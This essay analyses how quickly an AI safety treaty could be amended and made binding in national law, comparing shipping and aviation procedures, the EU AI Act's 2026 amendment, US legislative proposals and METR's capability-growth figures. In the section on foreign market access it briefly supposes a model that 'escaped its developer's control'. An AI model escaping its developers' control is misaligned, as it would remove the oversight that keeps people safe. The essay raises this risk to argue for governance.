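No AI treaty was in force in early December 2026, so nobody has yet had to update one. The best guide is the record of shipping and aviation amendments and the dates of national AI laws. An ICAO-style procedure could bind states to a new safety threshold about eight months after a vote. Companies would probably not have to comply until later, because the US Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI (the most capable models) and EU technical standards have taken longer to write than legislation.

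### The only AI treaty so far

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. In June 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, which had ratified it on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). In late October, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still listed the EU as the only signatory to have ratified.

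The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after three more months have passed, as the Council of Europe explained when Canada and Japan signed. Even if four more signatories had ratified in the first week of December 2026, the convention would not have bound anyone until April 2027.

The Council of Europe's AI convention sets out general principles on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has no annex of thresholds or tests, and no quick way to add one. Under Article 28, an amendment enters into force thirty days after every party has accepted it, and silence does not count as acceptance. One slow party would therefore delay the amendment for everybody, whereas under SOLAS it would leave only its own ships unbound.

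Each party also chooses how it implements the convention for private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them, while Ukraine has declared that it will take other appropriate measures. The EU will rely on its AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets rules for AI systems according to their risks. European companies' duties under the convention therefore depend on a law that the EU can change by itself. The EU postponed parts of that law ten weeks after ratifying the convention.

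### Proposals modelled on IMO and ICAO

Several researchers have proposed a system closer to those for shipping and aviation. *International governance of civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies, for meeting international oversight standards. Certified countries could ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to sell them specialised chips.

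This would give governments that legislate late more to fear than they have at IMO, where states seldom face consequences for missing legislation. But the idea leaves open how quickly a standard could change, and how long a certified country would have to write the change into law before losing its certificate. The threat would also be hard to carry out against the United States, because a country that shut out American AI over a late regulation would hurt its own businesses, and they would complain immediately.

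*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a similar body that would set standards and help countries apply them. It cites IMO, ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, as organisations that monitor whether states adopt good regulations and sometimes whether they enforce them. It also raises the possibility that countries with inadequate AI governance could lose access to powerful models. Many of the states that fall behind at IMO are willing to keep up but lack staff, so help with drafting would do more for a small country than the threat of losing access.

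Other proposals combine functions from ICAO, the International Atomic Energy Agency and scientific bodies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), which reviews this literature, also discusses the possibility that AI governance will be divided among overlapping institutions. That could slow national law even if each institution worked quickly. If several AI bodies amended separate rules for the same models, ministries would have a queue of amendments to put into national law, as they already do with ICAO's many annexes.

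More recently, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) looked at how IMO and ICAO combine standards, accident investigation and audits, and concluded that AI governance cannot simply copy existing institutions. The comparison is still useful for timing, because a legislature has to do much the same work whether a rule concerns ships or AI.

### How much AI changes in 8, 18 and 42 months

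METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that this length doubles about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. If the trend holds, the length will double t ÷ 3.6 times during a delay of t months.

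| Delay | Source of the figure | Doublings | Task length multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | ICAO's small amendment of April 2025 | 2.2 | about 5 |
| 18 months | shortest international interval under SOLAS | 5 | 32 |
| 24 months | British minister's estimate for one national instrument | 6.7 | about 100 |
| 42 months | average interval under the four-year SOLAS cycle | 11.7 | about 3,250 |

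Five doublings from 27 hours give 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. If the trend continued through the 42-month delay, the figure would be more than 40 years of work. The table illustrates scale and is not a forecast, since the trend may not last that long.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more allowance for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although the task lengths were much less certain. Because growth compounds, a 10% change in the doubling time either way still puts the 42-month multiple anywhere between about 1,600 and 8,000, while the eight-month multiple stays between four and six.

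A more basic objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and the gap was growing. If Naam is right, the table overstates how fast useful ability grows. But even if the doubling time were twice as long, the tasks AI can complete would become almost six times as long during the shortest SOLAS interval.

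Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Four years is also the interval between the dates when amendments to SOLAS, the international treaty on ship safety, enter into force.

A treaty's safety rule can become outdated before it takes effect because AI models keep changing. Suppose the parties vote to require safety tests for any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power, so by the time the rule takes effect, some models below the threshold may be as dangerous as those it was meant to cover. Negotiators could partly allow for this by basing the threshold on the models they expect to exist by then, rather than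 those they know of when they vote.

### Few legislatures, including a slow one

Most frontier developers are in the United States or China, so a rule about training frontier models needs to become law in far fewer countries than a rule about fire pumps. If each state has an independent 90% chance of being on time, there is an 81% chance that two states will both be on time, compared with a 12% chance that all of twenty states will be.

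The advantage is smaller than it sounds, because one of the two countries is the United States, which was years late in adopting rules on both voice recorders and dangerous goods. If a rule works only when every frontier developer follows it, the protection begins when the slower country adopts it. Amodei has made the same argument about companies, writing that one defector is enough to put the public at risk.

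The number of countries whose laws matter could also grow. A developer can rent a data centre abroad, and anyone can run a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public. A rule on how people use AI would need laws in almost every country.

Congress would have to start nearly from scratch. On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five elements for a federal law:

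- companies would assess the risks of frontier models;
- government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models;
- evaluators would work inside the companies, with access close to an employee's;
- a speed limit would stop AI from improving itself without human involvement;
- the law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

A law like this would matter for a treaty because it would give a federal agency powers it could use again each time the treaty changed. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that US legislation has largely stalled. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and want to legislate, but one professor of public affairs interviewed for the article expects President Trump to veto anything they pass. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate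 AI*, describes the proposal's reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Anthropic would have to follow the law but might find it easier to comply than smaller rivals would, so its support doesn't prove that the proposal is sound.

California moved faster. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect the following January. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to update definitions like this one, but the legislature still has to pass any change. *Trust but Verify*, a study of the law's first year by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), argues that California's choices in implementing it will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. Several leading developers are based in the state. But a state law cannot meet the federal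 government's obligations under a treaty, and Congress could override it.

The executive branch can sometimes act without waiting for Congress. In his essay, Amodei credits the White House with steps towards an incident reporting hotline with China. Governments can agree to share what they already know without a new law, but they usually need one to make a company tell them more.

### What the EU's changes to its AI Act show

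The EU's AI Act is the best example of an AI law being revised on a documented timeline. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing some of the Act's deadlines and simplifying other parts. The European Parliament approved the change on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 8 July as the date of final adoption. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July.

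| Part of the AI Act | Old date | New date | Postponement |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems listed by use | August 2026 | December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 | 12 months |

Eight months from proposal to law is fast, about a third of the British minister's estimate for one shipping instrument. But the EU had a strong reason to hurry, since the first of the old deadlines was 2 August, six days after the amendment entered into force. The amendment also mostly gave companies more time, and governments tend to grant relief quickly, as the European Commission did with voice recorders in 2020.

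The same amendment also tightened the law by banning AI tools that make fake nude images of people and the use of AI to create child sexual abuse material. The bans applied from 2 December 2026, a little over a year after the Commission proposed the package. This is a useful benchmark for how long a prohibition takes when it has broad public support and the legislature is already working on the law.

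The technical standards took much longer. Under the AI Act, a system that follows official European standards is presumed to meet the law's requirements. In May 2023, the Commission asked two standards bodies to write the standards for high-risk systems. They missed the April 2025 deadline and a second one that August. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows that they had published one standard by then, on quality management, 41 months after the request. The missing standards were one of the EU's reasons for postponing the Act's deadlines.

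For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the Commission had not requested standards and instead points companies to a code of practice. Following the code can help a company show that it complies, but does not bring the same legal presumption of compliance as following a standard.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. Raposo thinks the main problem is that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, which a later date doesn't fix. People who want stricter rules could object to the delay for the opposite reason. The Parliament defended the delay as a way to prevent legal uncertainty, though companies had spent the months before the vote unsure whether to prepare for August 2026 or December 2027.

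The case resembles ICAO's trouble with distress tracking, where the compliance date also came before the equipment was ready. A regulator can require "adequate testing" from a fixed date, but companies need to know which tests count as adequate. If an AI treaty adopted a new test before anyone had written the procedure, all member countries would face this problem at once, however quickly their legislatures acted.

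### What could take the place of a foreign port

Foreign ports often make shipowners comply with an amendment before the shipowners' own governments have made it law. AI models can't be inspected in port as ships can, so an AI treaty would need another point at which a foreign government could refuse them entry.

Access to a large market is the closest equivalent to port state control. The EU's declaration under the Council of Europe convention covers companies that place AI systems on the European market, or make them available or use them there. An American developer that wants European customers therefore has to follow EU rules whatever Congress does. If the EU put a treaty amendment into its law on time, it could partly make up for a delay in American law, as a port state does when a flag state is late.

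But a developer can train a model and use it for its own research without selling it to anyone. That model could still be dangerous, for example if somebody stole it or it escaped its developer's control. Amodei wants the US government to be able to block training and internal use as well as commercial releases. Only the country where the developer works is well placed to block the first two.

Chips and cloud services offer a second point of control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates identity checks on cloud customers and records from cloud providers as a good fit for domestic regulation. It suggests that countries could harmonise these measures without a formal treaty, by agreeing on common standards and reviewing each other, as they do for banks through the FATF. That would remove the objection window and the wait for entry into force, but the domestic lag would remain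 because countries would still have to update national law after each change.

The main gap, according to the same paper, is that a company with its own computers needs no cloud provider, whereas banks handle most large payments. Some of the biggest AI developers own their data centres, so a rule for cloud customers could miss them.

Refusing to sell chips is a stronger threat, but only the few countries in the supply chain can make it. The United States is one of them, so it could hardly be the target. Amodei also wants to keep blocking chip exports to China while the two countries coordinate on safety. If the controls stay in place whatever China does, they give it no incentive to write a safety amendment into law on time. Relaxing them in return would create that incentive, but it would also help a rival build stronger models.

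### Software changes quickly, but inspectors still need training

A company can change how it handles its models much faster than an airline can replace its aircraft. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators within a few months of promising to. It introduced a 14-day wait after training before a new model is allowed to help improve later ones, and it delayed training its next model from November to January to work on security and alignment. Anthropic chose these measures and could drop them, so they show that quick change is possible, but they don't show that every company would obey a new rule as quickly.

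Changes to hardware are slower. If an amendment required chips that report how much computing they do, manufacturers would have to design and produce them, and owners would keep using old chips for years. Developers also cannot update copies of a model whose weights people have already downloaded. These cases are more like the aircraft rules, and an amendment would need a long phase-in or would apply only to new products.

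Even for software, qualified people have to check the work. Aviation has had decades to train inspectors, but ICAO's member states still score much lower for qualified staff than for written regulations. An AI regulator would also compete for staff with companies that pay very well. If it adopted a new test of whether a model could help make a biological weapon, it would need people who understood both biology and the model.

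Inspectors also need access, and they may not be able to share what they learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an unusually open review of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. Much of that evidence could also be interpreted in more than one way. An evaluator who finds that a model is dangerous may have to ask another government to trust the finding, whereas a port inspector can usually show physical evidence, such as a cracked pipe.

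### Which legal tools suit which updates

Some treaty updates would require more work from national authorities than others. The table lists four kinds of update and the national tool that seems to suit each best.

| Update | National tool | Likely cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical threshold | ambulatory reference | the international interval |
| Test protocol | regulator's standing power to issue tests | writing tests and training evaluators |
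| Reporting duty | regulator's standing power, with penalties already in law | disputes over confidential information |
| Prohibition | new law, with an emergency power until it passes | the legislature |

**Numerical thresholds** are the easiest rules to update automatically, because a new number leaves national officials little to decide. If national law used an ambulatory reference, which adopts the treaty's figure as amended, a new figure would apply domestically without delay. The EU's AI Act comes close to this. Article 51 sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks, and lets the Commission change it. As with tacit acceptance of treaty amendments, the change takes effect under Article 97 unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by three months.

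The usual objections to automatic references concern parliamentary control and, in the United States, the constitution. Automatic references also pose a safety risk because they import weaker thresholds as readily as stricter ones. A treaty majority that wanted to exempt more models could loosen the law in every country that uses them at once. A national law could prevent this by adopting only changes that tighten the rule, but companies would then face different thresholds in different countries.

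Some numbers would need changing more often than others. Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. That wait is shorter than METR's doubling time, but changing it by amendment would take at least eight months, even on ICAO's timetable. It would be better for the treaty to set a range and let national regulators choose within it.

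**Test protocols** need a law that lets a regulator issue and revise them without returning to the legislature. The treaty body could first publish each new protocol as a voluntary version, as the IMO did for autonomous ships, so that evaluators could find its faults before it became compulsory. This would take time, and some developers would ignore the voluntary version, but the EU's experience suggests that skipping the practical work only moves the delay to a later stage.

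Opponents of standing powers worry about what an agency might do with them. Amodei, who supports letting the government block models, wants a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". In the United States, such a process would normally include notice and comment, which protects companies but slows updates. A law could shorten the comment period for tests that come from the treaty, but companies would then have less chance to point out that a test did not work.

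For **reporting duties**, deciding who may see the reports takes the longest. Once the law protects trade secrets and makes failure to report an offence, a regulator can add a question to a form in weeks. Amodei proposes that companies disclose serious incidents but share sensitive details only with independent evaluators or regulators. Treaty negotiators would have to decide whether those include foreign regulators, and a country whose companies are ahead in AI has good reason to keep them out. If the treaty leaves this decision to each country, every new reporting duty could reopen the argument.

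Prohibitions are the rules least suited to automatic adoption, because they can end a business or create a crime, and people are entitled to clear notice and a public decision. The EU's ban on tools for fake nude images took about a year through the ordinary legislative process. For sudden dangers, a regulator could have an emergency power to suspend an activity for a few months while the legislature decides. Critics would fear that governments would keep renewing the suspension, so the power should expire unless the legislature votes to keep it.

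Drafters could also require each state to pass its implementing law before it ratifies. The EU in effect did this with the Council of Europe convention, since the AI Act came 22 months earlier. This removes the first domestic delay but makes the treaty start later, and it might keep the United States out. It also doesn't help with updates unless the law includes powers to make them. Britain had laws for SOLAS and still built up a backlog of amendments. Drafters would therefore have to require that the law include a working power to adopt new thresholds and tests, which is harder to get through a legislature than a fixed list of duties.

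Finally, the treaty could set a deadline for national law and audit whether states meet it. A ten-year round of audits like IMO's would be far too slow for rules that may need revising every year. With only a few frontier states, an AI body could check all of them annually. It could start by asking each state when each amendment became binding on companies, a date that IMO and ICAO audits do not record. The checks would cost little, but governments that dislike foreign inspection would resist them. Missing a deadline would also need to have some consequence. Otherwise a busy ministry would have the same reason to put the treaty last as Britain's transport department had with IMO's rules.
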